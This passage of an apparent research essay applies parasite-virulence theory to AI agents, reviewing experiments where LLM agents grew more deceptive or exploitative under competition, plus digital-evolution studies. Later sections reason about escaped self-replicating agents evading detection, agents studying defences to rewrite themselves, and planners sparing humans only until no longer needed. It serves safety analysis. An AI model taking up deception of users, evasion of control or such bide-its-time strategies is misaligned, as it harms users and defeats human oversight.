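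If pleasantness and false reassurance go together, selection for an agreeable assistant would spread false reassurance in the same way. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a correlation that researchers already knew about, but developers may discover others only after selection has acted on them. Pilgrim and colleagues mention research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it misbehave in unrelated ways.

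The result depends on customers paying the same for wrong answers as for right ones. A customer who checked the arithmetic would soon stop paying a silent calculator. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to succeed where people verify the work. The experiment is therefore a better guide to markets for advice that users can't easily check than to markets for arithmetic.

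### Agents that know the game

Pilgrim and colleagues gave the agents no feedback, no memory and no information about how the market paid. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. The experiment therefore shows that selection can change behaviour without planning, but not how selection affects agents that plan. If the agents had been given the price of tokens, they could have shortened their answers in the first round, and the whole population might have become terse and inaccurate without any bankruptcies.

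In an earlier experiment, the agents did know what they were competing for. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a game in which each starts with 10 units. In every round, half of the agents decide how much to give to a partner, who receives double that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent is better off in the short run if it keeps its units. Donors can see how generous their partner was in the previous round, and how generous that partner's partner had been before that, up to three steps back.

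After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survive, and their instructions include this rule from the start. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and write their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models from 2024. On average, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. Groups of GPT-4o agents became less cooperative in every run.

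The models also differed when agents could spend units to destroy some of a partner's. Claude agents did better with this option and used it in only 0.06% of encounters, while Gemini agents used it in 14% and ended up poorer. The rule for survival was the same for every model, so predicting which strategies would spread also required knowing how the agents would treat each other, because that determined whether generosity helped an agent survive.

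Even Claude agents failed to build cooperation in two of the five runs. First-generation donors gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their units in those runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a certain level of generosity to get started. That is plausible, but even if early generosity made no difference, the two least generous runs would be the two failures one time in ten by chance.

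It is also unclear how much of the change selection caused. In the most successful Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes describe the tendency of generous Claude agents to survive more often as quite weak. They had no neutral condition, so they couldn't rule out that much of the trend came from newcomers revising the advice they had read. Agents that plan may do so when they revise advice.

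A newer experiment applied selection to finished strategies. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models the rules of three games, asked them for selfish or public-spirited strategies, and had them turn each strategy into a short program. Each of 512 simulated users then chose a model and an attitude (selfish or public-spirited), and their programs played the games in groups of 4 or 64.

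After each generation, every user compared earnings with another user chosen at random and sometimes copied that user's choice of model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if both had earned the same, and at most 73% if the other had earned far more. This went on for 2,000 generations.

In one game, each player can keep a unit or contribute it to a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. A player who contributes gets back 2/4 of that unit in a group of four, losing half of it, but only 2/64 in a group of 64, losing almost all of it. Willis and colleagues add that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of public-spirited players, who then earn more than most other users and attract imitators.

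| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pot | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Paying to prevent a disaster | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

The welfare scale runs from 0%, the lowest total the players could earn, to 100%, the highest. In large groups, selfish strategies took over in all three games and left users collectively far poorer than they could have been. This is better evidence than the arithmetic market that selection can prevail among agents that plan, because the models that wrote the strategies knew the rules.

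But the models wrote their strategies before the competition. A program could respond to other players within a game, but no model could rewrite its strategy after seeing the population turn selfish, and the assistants couldn't negotiate. Willis and colleagues also assumed that users imitate whoever earns more, which leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Their results depended on how strongly earnings influenced copying, although large groups had a greater risk of poor outcomes throughout.

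### Adaptation without selection between agents

Some experiments described as evolution have no variants competing to leave copies. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts by describing their services to a client, who can't see the profile listing each agent's real abilities and limits. The agents reviewed one bidding session, rewrote their own instructions, and were then tested again.

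All six models tested won more often after this single revision. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5 went from winning 6% of contracts to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. The revisions increased deception that was already common. Before any revision, agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model.

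Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, this means a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once nearly everyone uses it. Showing that requires a population in which honest and deceptive agents compete to leave copies. This experiment had no such population, and the whole effect came from agents revising their own behaviour.

It isn't obvious which versions selection would favour. Gemini agents steered towards honesty won every contract in one set of tests. They deceived in fewer turns, about 40%, but made more false claims per session than agents without such guidance. Instructions written to produce deception carried over better to nine new kinds of contract. Qwen agents with these instructions won every time, compared with 67% for Qwen agents steered towards honesty. If companies reused prompts across many jobs, that versatility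 could help deceptive prompts spread.

Training can produce a similar change. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the version most readers preferred. By their count, harmful behaviour increased after training in nine of ten comparisons.

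Some of the increases look larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. Disinformation in the Qwen model's posts rose by 189% with one training method, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The exception was a fall in disinformation in the Llama model's posts, from 7.8% to 5.5%.

Only messages compete in this procedure. It changes one set of weights, and no model leaves more copies than another. Predicting what a market would do next requires knowing whether the more harmful model also attracts more customers. The trained Llama model probably would, since people preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). If a company made copies in proportion to sales, a rare trained version competing with ordinary ones would leave about 12% more copies than each ordinary one.

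By contrast, one training method made the Qwen model slightly less honest without making it more competitive. Its rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but simulated customers preferred its pitches only 50.08% of the time. Selection between models would hardly have spread this change, but a developer would have spread it by replacing every copy with the newly trained version.

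### Parasites that nobody designed

Computer programs that can't plan have evolved some of the relationships that biologists study in parasites. The best-known example is Tierra, a simulated computer built by the biologist Thomas Ray. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions, where Ray placed an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Occasional errors produced variants, which competed for memory and processing time.

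Ray gave the programs no goal beyond copying themselves. Each program could write only to its own memory, but it could run its neighbours' instructions. Some variants became parasites that reproduced by running a neighbour's copying instructions. Some hosts then became immune. According to *immunity*, a web page about Tierra, the parasites usually returned after a time and overcame the defences, so the advantage alternated between hosts and parasites.

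Next came *hyper-parasites*, hosts that exploited the parasites. They captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to make more copies of themselves (Ray, 1996). According to an account published by the festival Ars Electronica, the parasites then went extinct, and the hyper-parasites became so closely related that some evolved to reproduce only in groups. In the same account, cheats then inserted themselves between the cooperating programs, which copied the cheats instead.

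This history partly supports Boudry's claim that arms races seldom end in permanent victory. One kind of parasite did lose for good, but exploitation returned in another form. The history also supports Müller and colleagues' warning that cheating and parasitism emerge even in very simple systems of self-copying programs. Neither result required intelligence or a wish to exploit anyone.

Ray ran the programs only on a simulated computer, partly because he feared that machine code evolving on real computers could turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

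Avida, a later system, allows more controlled experiments. According to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, Avida's parasites can't obtain processing time themselves, so they take it from a host, which then reproduces less. A parasite can infect a host only if it performs at least one of the same logical tasks. Hosts can therefore become resistant by evolving the ability to perform an unusual task, and parasites can infect new hosts by evolving the same ability.

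Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, found that arms races between host and parasite programs can produce more complex traits and make genomes better at evolving further. *Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile* says that Avida's hosts and parasites behave much like the ones biologists observe in nature.

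Tierra and Avida support the premise that biological findings can apply to software, most directly for programs that resemble viruses, with random mutations and no foresight. Avida is weaker evidence than Tierra about how parasitism begins, because its free-living programs can't become parasites and researchers have to introduce them. In Tierra, parasites appeared unplanned. Even so, unplanned results are common in digital evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Avida programs evolved an unintended way to duplicate their entire genomes.

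### Evolving programs with language models

Newer experiments combine digital evolution with language models, either as the things that evolve or as the source of variation. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), the replicators are small models. Each model writes out a program that, when run, trains a new model to write the same program. Mistakes in the written program are the mutations.

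In the simplest version, about 70% of the offspring were exact copies, and every mutated one failed to reproduce. Prompts seem to tolerate change much better than the code did. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, every agent submitted an answer in every round, even after many rewrites of its prompt. But a language model did the rewriting, and random changes to letters might have been more destructive.

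Hintze then added lines that could mutate without breaking the program and that controlled how well each new model learned. In a population of 100 with a fixed budget of computing power, two mutations raised the share of offspring that were exact copies from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations.

In another population, Hintze selected parents by how little they had trained, without checking whether their offspring could reproduce. A mutant that barely trained was chosen for 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation. A developer that copied whichever agent finished its work fastest could make a similar mistake, although it could also notice the mistake and restore an older version.

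Traits can also decay when selection does not preserve them. One of Hintze's lineages could answer 100 factual questions at the start, but only copying well and efficiently affected which offspring continued the line. After 300 steps, it answered 84. In the token market, by contrast, accuracy fell because selection favoured prompts that led to errors.

Hintze also let models copy their own weights with small random changes. Many of these populations died out, and twelve survived by evolving a way to switch off mutation. Those twelve then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. An escaped AI system that only duplicated its weights would not evolve either.

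For larger models, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Hintze had a model with 600 million parameters teach a newly made copy from its own output. After about two days on one powerful chip, the copy had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a game in which short programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. A language model supplied the mutations by rewriting the programs, and the best new program had to beat all previous winners. Programs evolved against a single opponent could each defeat only about 28% of a set of human-written programs. Over more rounds against a growing list of opponents, the winners became better overall, and separate runs produced winners that behaved increasingly alike.

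That convergence suggests selection can lead to similar results from different starting points, even when a capable designer proposes the changes. But language models wrote the changes in every run, so their shared programming habits may explain some of the similarity. The evolving programs themselves don't plan, and they have rivals rather than hosts.

### The combination that is missing

No experiment so far appears to combine the three conditions needed to test whether findings about parasites apply to AI systems that plan. The agents must be able to plan for what the market rewards, they must inherit differences that affect how many copies they leave, and they must depend on a host that their behaviour can harm, so that harming the host can also harm them.

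| Experiment | Can the competitors plan for what pays? | What do copies inherit? | Can they harm something they depend on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic market | No | Prompts | No |
| Giving game | Yes | Strategies, which newcomers revise | Only through each other's generosity |
| Games with 512 users | Only before play starts | Choice of model and attitude | A shared resource, in one game |
| Tierra and Avida | No | Program code | Yes, other programs |
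| Self-replicating models | No | Program code or weights | No |

For agents that plan, the shared resource in Willis and colleagues' experiment is the closest thing to a host. Players who harvest too much reduce what they can harvest later, and if everyone overharvests at once, nothing grows back. But each new game starts with a full stock. The resource also can't defend itself as a host with an immune system can, or leave as a dissatisfied customer can.

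In other simulations, agents plan and reproduce but don't pass on how they plan. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' attributes, with mutations, but the same trained model makes every agent's decisions. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that agents in a simulated landscape reproduced without being told to, and interprets this as a sign of an intrinsic drive. The models might equally have been imitating descriptions of living things in their training data. All the agents also began with identical prompts, so selection had little inherited variation to act on at first.

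An extension of Pilgrim and colleagues' market could fill the gap. The agents would advise simulated firms, and a firm that acted on too many wrong answers would go bankrupt and stop paying them. In half of the runs, the agents would receive the payment rules and a record of earlier rounds. Prompts would be copied according to profit in half of the informed runs and half of the uninformed runs, with the most profitable ones chosen, and at random in the rest.

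Planning would be the better explanation if informed agents exploited the firms equally whether copying depended on profit or was random. If they exploited the firms much more when copying depended on profit, that would be evidence that selection acts on planners too. The experiment could then vary how easily an agent finds a new firm after ruining the last one, to test whether agents exploit a firm less when they depend on it more.

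## When parasites spare their hosts, and whether AI meets the conditions

Biologists have asked for more than a century whether a parasite harms its host less when it depends on that host more. Current theory predicts less harm only under particular conditions, which we can compare with the conditions that AI systems face. This theory replaced the view, long held by most biologists, that dependence does reduce harm and that parasites would therefore evolve to be harmless.

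### Why biologists gave up the old belief

Virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host, and most models measure it as the extra death rate that infection causes. *Death is overrated* summarises the old reasoning that a highly virulent parasite risks killing its host, which would leave it less time to infect others. By this reasoning, a disease might be deadly when it first enters a species but should then become milder.

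The evidence did not support a universal trend of parasites evolving towards harmlessness. Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019), in *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, report little evidence of virulence falling over time and say that it rose for a while in some new diseases. Critics were already objecting to the idea of a universal trend in the 1940s, according to *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses*, and experiments never confirmed it.

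The old reasoning also left out that the activity that harms the host benefits the parasite. Parasites multiply by using their host's resources, and a parasite that multiplies more is usually more likely to reach another host. A strain that barely multiplied might leave its host healthy but infect no others. In 1982 Roy Anderson and Robert May built this trade-off into a mathematical model.

### The trade-off model

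Anderson and May compared strains by R₀, the average number of hosts that one infected host goes on to infect when nearly all the others are still susceptible. In a simplified form:

R₀ = β(α)/(*m* + α)

Here α is the virulence and *m* is the rate at which infections end for other reasons, such as recovery or an unrelated death. An infection therefore lasts 1/(*m* + α) on average. An infected host infects others at rate β(α), which may depend on virulence.

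If β were the same for every strain, the harmless strain would have the highest R₀ and the old belief would be correct. Suppose instead that β = 3√α, so a strain that is four times as virulent spreads twice as fast.

| Virulence (α) | R₀ when *m* = 0.1 | R₀ when *m* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

R₀ is highest when α equals *m*. A small increase ε in virulence raises transmission by a fraction of about ε/(2α) and shortens the infection by a fraction of about ε/(*m* + α), and these fractions are equal when α = *m*. So if *m* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the best virulence also rises from 0.1 to 0.4, because a parasite that will soon lose its host anyway gains little by keeping it alive.

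The result depends on how β rises with α. If β is proportional to α*ᵏ*, with *k* between 0 and 1, the best virulence is *km*/(1 − *k*). This equals *m* when *k* is 0.5, as in the table, but nine times *m* when *k* is 0.9. When *k* reaches 1, selection always favors more virulence. The model therefore predicts restraint only if added virulence brings diminishing gains in transmission.

It also assumes that the parasite has already settled in the population. In *Beyond R0 maximisation*, Lion and Metz (2018) dispute the widespread view that evolution always maximises R₀. Early in an epidemic, when susceptible hosts are plentiful, the strain that spreads fastest wins, even if it kills its hosts quickly. In the example, the number of infections then grows at a rate of 3√α − *m* − α, which is highest when α is 2.25, whatever *m* is.

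*The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that fits this prediction, using two strains of a virus that infects bacteria. One strain mostly burst its host cells to reach new ones, while the other mostly stayed inside and passed to the cells' descendants. The destructive strain dominated early in the epidemic, and the milder one took over once most cells were infected. A mathematical model had predicted this result.

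### Users who leave and models that developers retire

One can apply the model to AI by treating each user's relationship with an agent as an infection. Suppose an agent's maker spends its earnings from the agent on finding new users, so agents that extract more money from their users also spread faster. Then α is the rate at which users leave because the agent has harmed them, and *m* is the rate at which they leave for other reasons, such as a cheaper rival.

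With monthly rates, an *m* of 0.1 means that a user the agent never harmed would stay for ten months on average, and an *m* of 0.4 means two and a half months. If the trade-off had the same shape as in the example, selection in the second market would favour agents that drove users away four times as fast. So easy switching, which usually protects customers, could also favour agents that take what they can from users before the users leave. It would still protect customers if it made them much quicker to leave an agent that harmed them.

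Developers also end these relationships when they retire a model. This adds to *m* when the model's weights are what is being copied, because they lose all their users, but not when it is a sales prompt that the company moves to the next model with its users intact. Frequent retirement may therefore favour exploitative weights without favouring exploitative prompts.

The prediction about *m* has some experimental support. Cressler and colleagues cite several experiments in which parasites became more virulent when researchers made hosts die early. But in another experiment, parasites became less virulent when researchers regularly replaced 80% of the hosts, probably because fewer strains were then competing inside each host. Rapid turnover of users might similarly leave fewer agents competing for the same person's money.

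A new AI product may resemble a new epidemic. While many people have yet to try it, a version that gains users quickly can outgrow its rivals even if most of those users soon regret signing up. Selection for restraint would strengthen only once new users became harder to find.

### Rabbits and myxoma virus

The best-known case of a parasite becoming milder began in 1950, when scientists released myxoma virus in Australia to control rabbits. Mosquitoes spread the virus, which cut rabbit numbers by over 90%, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*.

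*Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original strain killed 99.8% of infected rabbits, usually in 10 to 12 days. Somewhat milder strains soon replaced it because their hosts lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. Most strains collected between 1951 and 1980 killed 60% to 95% of laboratory rabbits, which survived for 17 to 28 days on average.

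This is the intermediate virulence that the trade-off model predicts. The virus became milder only as far as mildness helped it spread, and it still killed most of the laboratory rabbits it infected.

The wild rabbits then evolved resistance, and the virus changed again. Some strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original had. Kerr and colleagues tested more recent strains, and three of the first five killed every rabbit within 13 days. They caution that these results aren't directly comparable with the early ones, because the modern strains kill differently, by suppressing the immune system so severely that bacteria spread through the body.

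Laboratory rabbits suffered most from this arms race because their ancestors had taken no part in it. Similarly, if experienced users learn to resist an AI agent's sales tactics, selection may favour more forceful tactics that still work on them, which would leave people who have never used such an agent worse off than before.

### How strong the general evidence is

One famous case can't show that the trade-off is common. Acevedo and colleagues searched more than 6,000 papers and found 29 studies with usable data on the relationships the model assumes. Parasites that multiplied faster inside their hosts did more harm and spread more. But the studies did not establish that either relationship levels off, as it must for the model to predict restraint.

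The direct link between virulence and transmission is even less certain. Nine studies measured it and together showed no clear relationship in either direction. Only one study had suitable data on whether hosts recover more slowly from virulent strains. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that the evidence partly supports the model and that its central relationship needs many more studies.

Comparisons between species also fit the theory poorly. Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues (2017), in *Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens*, compared 61 pathogens and found that the slower-growing ones were more virulent, the opposite of what they expected. The model compares strains that face the same trade-off, and tuberculosis and the common cold probably don't, so this finding doesn't refute it. But it does mean one can't infer a parasite's virulence from a single trait such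 as growth rate.

Nobody yet knows whether the curve levels off for AI. An agent that doubled its charges and spent the extra money on advertising might gain many more users or hardly any. If the curve doesn't level off, the model gives no reason to expect restraint, even in a market where agents lose every user they ruin.

### Rivals inside the same host

The simple model also assumes one strain per host. When several unrelated strains share a host, a strain that exploits the host less leaves more resources for the others, and the host may die just as soon. Theory usually predicts higher virulence in this case. Cressler and colleagues report that in mice with malaria, the most virulent strain competed best and dominated mixed infections. In water fleas with a bacterial disease, the deadliest strains also dominated transmission.

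Many people use several AI products, which may compete for their attention and money. Suppose a user will cancel every subscription if they lose more than $100 a month, and five agents from different companies each take $20. An agent that cuts its take to $10 gives up half its income, and a rival can take the other $10 without driving the user away. Restraint is more profitable if one company runs all five agents, because that company keeps whatever future income it protects. Similarly, parasites tend to evolve lower virulence when the strains sharing a host are closely related, because a strain that spares the host mostly benefits its own kin.

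Parasites that can't travel far are also more likely to spare their hosts, because a virulent strain soon runs out of uninfected hosts nearby. Several experiments with bacteria and their viruses found that restricted movement favours milder strains. AI products sold online have few such limits, since a company that has run out of new customers in one city can advertise in another the next day.

### Waiting without a host

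Some parasites can survive for long periods outside any host, so they lose less by killing their current one. Biologists call this idea the "curse of the pharaoh", after the story that Lord Carnarvon died because he entered Tutankhamun's tomb.

Rafaluk, Gildenhard and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid evolution of virulence leading to host extinction under host-parasite coevolution*, studied how a parasite's virulence evolved in flour beetles. The parasite releases spores only when an infected beetle larva dies, and the spores stay infectious for a long time. The researchers set up 21 infected populations and passed most of the old flour, with its spores, to each new generation. All 21 populations died out within five transfers. In an earlier experiment with the same two species, researchers collected spores from dead larvae instead, and virulence fell.

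Parasites from the populations with the lowest starting dose had become deadlier, but those from the intermediate dose showed no consistent change. Spores had also built up to about a million per gram of flour in every treatment, and the researchers had added more each generation. The beetles may therefore have died out partly because of the number of spores, as well as the parasite's evolution.

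Model weights and prompts on a disk last even better than spores. A developer can withdraw an agent after a scandal and release it again under another name, or a stranger can download an open model years after its last user left. So losing every current user is a smaller setback for an agent than losing every host is for most parasites. This affects selection only if people bring old versions back, and they may have little reason to revive one that failed.

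### Protection that lets deadlier strains spread

Since 1970, farmers have vaccinated chickens against Marek's disease, a viral illness. Biologists call the vaccines "leaky" because they keep birds alive but don't stop them from catching the virus and passing it on.

In the first experiment in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) infected vaccinated and unvaccinated chickens with five strains of a virus. The two deadliest strains killed every unvaccinated bird within ten days, before it had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds shed less virus on any given day but survived far longer, so they shed roughly thousands of times more in total.

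Read and colleagues then housed infected birds with healthy, unvaccinated companions. When the infected birds were unvaccinated and had one of the two deadliest strains, none of their companions caught it. When the infected birds were vaccinated, every companion caught it and died.

These experiments show that vaccination can sustain strains that would otherwise be too deadly to spread. Read and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show that vaccination caused those strains to evolve. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* points out that the disease had already become much worse in the 1960s, when farmers began keeping large flocks in crowded conditions. Farmers also halved the age at which they slaughter meat chickens, which raises *m* and could have favoured virulence by itself.

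The wider theory is disputed too. In *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, Bull and Antia (2022) observe that it relies heavily on one form of trade-off. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* adds that vaccinated animals often carry less of the pathogen, so those around them may receive a smaller dose and get less sick.

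We can show the effect of protection by adding one number, *c*, to the trade-off model. Let *x* be how hard a parasite exploits its host, and let infections end at a rate of *m* + *cx*, where *c* is how much exploitation shortens them. If transmission is 3√*x*, the best level of exploitation for the parasite is *m*/*c*.

| Effect of exploitation on the length of infection | *c* | Best exploitation when *m* = 0.1 |
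|---|---|---|
| A leaky vaccine prevents three in four deaths | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| No protection | 1 | 0.1 |
| People also remove infected hosts, three for each one that the infection kills | 4 | 0.025 |

If nearly every host has the leaky vaccine, exploitation rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Vaccinated hosts then die at a rate of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, the same rate as before the vaccine, while unvaccinated hosts die at four times that rate. A real vaccine can do better. Read and colleagues note that vaccination has greatly reduced farmers' losses from Marek's disease, even though the virus has evolved.

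Refunds could act like a leaky vaccine. If a bank refunds customers whom a shopping agent overcharges, they have less reason to drop the agent. Versions that overcharge more can then keep spreading, and people whose banks don't give refunds pay the full overcharge. The bank could avoid this by making the agent's owner pay for the refunds, since overcharging would then no longer fund the agent's spread.

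The last row of the table describes control aimed at the most harmful parasites. Farmers may cull birds that look sick, for example, and *Death is overrated* considers whether such detection could drive the evolution of virulence. In this model, withdrawing AI agents on a fixed schedule raises *m* and favours exploitation, while withdrawing those that do the most harm raises *c* and favours restraint.

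### When imperfect control makes things worse

Targeted withdrawal works only if people can tell which agents are harmful, and it favours agents that hide the harm, as Müller and colleagues warn. The comparison with vaccines suggests that the kind of control also matters. According to Cressler and colleagues, theory predicts that vaccines that block infection or transmission won't raise virulence, and could lower it where several strains share a host. Most widely used human vaccines block transmission, and Read and colleagues note that they have apparently not made their target diseases more virulent.

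A vaccine that blocks transmission can still favour strains it doesn't protect against. But a variant that evades control has to arise before selection can spread it, and strong control leaves fewer chances for one to arise. Suppose 10,000 copies of a self-replicating agent have escaped, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being a new variant that defenders can't detect. If defenders halve the population every generation, about 20,000 copies will ever exist, and the chance that any of them is undetectable is about 2%. If defenders shrink it by only 1% a generation, about a million copies will exist, and the chance is about 63%.

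This assumes that variants arise by chance. An agent that could work out how it was being detected might rewrite itself after the first few losses, and population size would then matter much less.

Boudry notes that people have wiped out only one infectious human disease, smallpox, but he thinks computer viruses are the closest existing comparison for escaped AI. Some alter their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have caught up with each new kind long before it reached every computer. Computer viruses show that imperfect control can be good enough for decades, but they are weaker evidence about agents that could study the defences, because human programmers have had to invent most of the viruses' new tricks.

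### Hosts can survive without restraint

Boudry's reassurance that parasites almost never kill off their host populations doesn't depend on parasites being mild. De Castro and Bolker (2005), in *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction*, explain that in the simplest models a parasite always dies out before its host does. These models assume that the parasite has only one host species and spreads less easily as hosts become rarer, so each infected host eventually infects fewer than one other on average while some hosts still remain.

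In the worked example with *m* = 0.1, a strain with a virulence of 0.1 has an R₀ of 4.7, so it starts to decline once fewer than about 21% of the original hosts are left to infect. A strain with a virulence of 2.25 has an R₀ of only 1.9, so it starts to decline below about 52%. Because the deadlier strain runs short of hosts sooner, its high virulence can allow the host population to survive.

This protection fails if either assumption is wrong. According to de Castro and Bolker, the causes of extinction that field studies cite most often are a small initial host population and a reservoir, meaning another host in which the parasite can persist. A parasite can also wipe out its host if it spreads just as easily when hosts are rare, as a sexually transmitted disease may.

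The fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, is an example of how bad the result can be. People have helped spread it around the world. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, estimate that this fungus and a close relative have contributed to the decline of at least 501 species. Of these, 90 are confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 have lost more than 90% of their numbers. Only 12% of the declining species show any sign of recovery.

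Scheele and colleagues attribute the damage partly to the fungus's many hosts. It can persist in the environment and in species that tolerate it while it kills off the others. It has also remained highly virulent. Losing one frog species does the fungus little harm, so selection hardly favours sparing that species. The declines peaked in the 1980s, but scientists didn't identify the fungus until 1998.

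Boudry's "almost never" may still be accurate. The 90 species are about 1% of all known amphibians, and most parasites do nothing comparable. But most of the parasites biologists can study have lived with their hosts for a very long time, and any that destroyed their hosts long ago are missing from the record. A new parasite that can live on many hosts is more dangerous than the average one.

AI resembles the fungus in some of these respects. The same model can serve banks, schools and armies, so it could ruin one kind of customer and persist among the rest. An online agent may also reach the last few customers in a market as easily as the first. Unlike the fungus, AI still depends on one species, humans, for its power and chips. If people became too few to supply these, AI systems might stop working while some people were still alive. That could prevent human extinction even if AI showed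 no restraint, but only after a catastrophe, and only if AI systems still needed people then.

### Civilization as the only host

When the hosts are users or firms, a variant that ruins its hosts can lose ground to one that doesn't. Selection can't work this way when the only host is human civilization, because all the variants share it.

Suppose a reckless variant leaves 1.1 copies of itself and a careful one leaves 1. The reckless variant then damages the world economy so badly that every AI system leaves 20% fewer copies. The figures fall to 0.88 and 0.80, but their ratio is still 1.1, so the reckless variant's share keeps growing. Selection would continue to favour it until the economy collapsed and both variants died out.

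Similar cases occur inside single hosts. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* describes "short-sighted" evolution, in which a virulent mutant outcompetes its relatives within one host even though this leads to a dead end. Cancer is a familiar example, since the cells that divide fastest take over a tumour and die with the patient. Animals have evolved defences against cancer because those without them left fewer offspring, but no population of civilizations has evolved defences against AI in that way.

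One reply is that civilization is divided into more than one host. Suppose two regions have separate AI industries with 100 agents each. In the first region 90 agents are careful and 10 are reckless, and in the second the numbers are reversed. Reckless agents leave 10% more copies than careful ones within each region, but they wreck the second region's economy, so every agent there leaves half as many copies as it otherwise would. Across both regions, the number of careful agents falls from 100 to 95, while the number of reckless ones falls from 100 to about 60. The careful agents' share of the total rises from 50% to 61%, even though their share within each region falls.

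This works only if the regions differ and the damage stays in the region where it was done. If each region had 50 agents of each kind, the reckless ones would gain overall. Companies that sell the same model worldwide make regions more alike, and some of the worst harms, such as an engineered pandemic, would cross borders. Separate national AI industries would strengthen selection between regions, but only for harms that stay within one country.

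A second reply is that most agents that would harm civilization would harm their users first. A user who loses money to a deceptive agent will usually stop using it. Selection by many users could therefore protect civilization as a side effect. This is probably true for many kinds of deception and carelessness. This protection fails when an agent benefits its own user at everyone else's expense. For example, an agent that is very good at breaking into other companies' computers might keep its customers satisfied until the damage became widespread.

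The strongest reply seems to be that civilization can protect itself by foresight. Rabbits became resistant to myxoma virus only because most of those without resistance died, whereas people can ban a dangerous kind of agent before it destroys anything, without another civilization having to perish first. But safety then depends on human planning, and we can learn little about whether that planning will succeed from how parasites treat their hosts. The single-host argument therefore shows that we can't rely on selection among AI systems to prevent AI from destroying civilization, but not that AI will do so.

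### A parasite that plans

An AI system that plans could show restraint even if selection doesn't favor it. It can predict that destroying civilization would cut off its own electricity, whereas selection would produce restraint only if systems that destroyed their civilizations lost out to rivals in others.

Planning also changes how a system treats individual users. Suppose an agent's goal is to make money, and it can earn 1 unit a month by serving a user honestly, or take 5 units at once and lose the user. If users leave for other reasons at a rate of 0.1 a month, honest service will earn about 10 units, so the agent earns more by sparing the user. If they leave at a rate of 0.4, honest service will earn only 2.5 units, so the agent earns more by taking the 5. A planner therefore responds to *m* in the same direction as an evolving parasite, but it can do so on its first day, without any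 selection.

Some real parasites also adjust to their circumstances. Cressler and colleagues describe parasites that mostly spread to their host's offspring while the host is reproducing quickly, and switch to infecting unrelated hosts when it isn't. Selection can produce such a rule when a parasite's ancestors have met the same situation many times, whereas a planner can respond to a new situation, such as the first year in which AI systems could run their own power plants.

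Prudence may not prevent damage when many AI systems plan separately. Suppose each of 100 systems can gain 1 unit by an act that does 10 units of damage, shared equally among all of them. Each system bears only 0.1 units of the damage it causes, so it does better by acting, whatever the others do. If they all act, each gains 1 unit and loses 10. Foresight alone wouldn't prevent this, but they could avoid it by agreeing to hold back or by caring about the group's total.

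A planner might also spare people only until it no longer needs them. How well this would work depends partly on whether the system can expect to last that long. If a model has a 50% chance of being retired each year, it has about a 0.1% chance of still being in use after ten years. Waiting makes sense for such a model only if its successors will share its aims, it can escape, or someone may later revive its stored weights.

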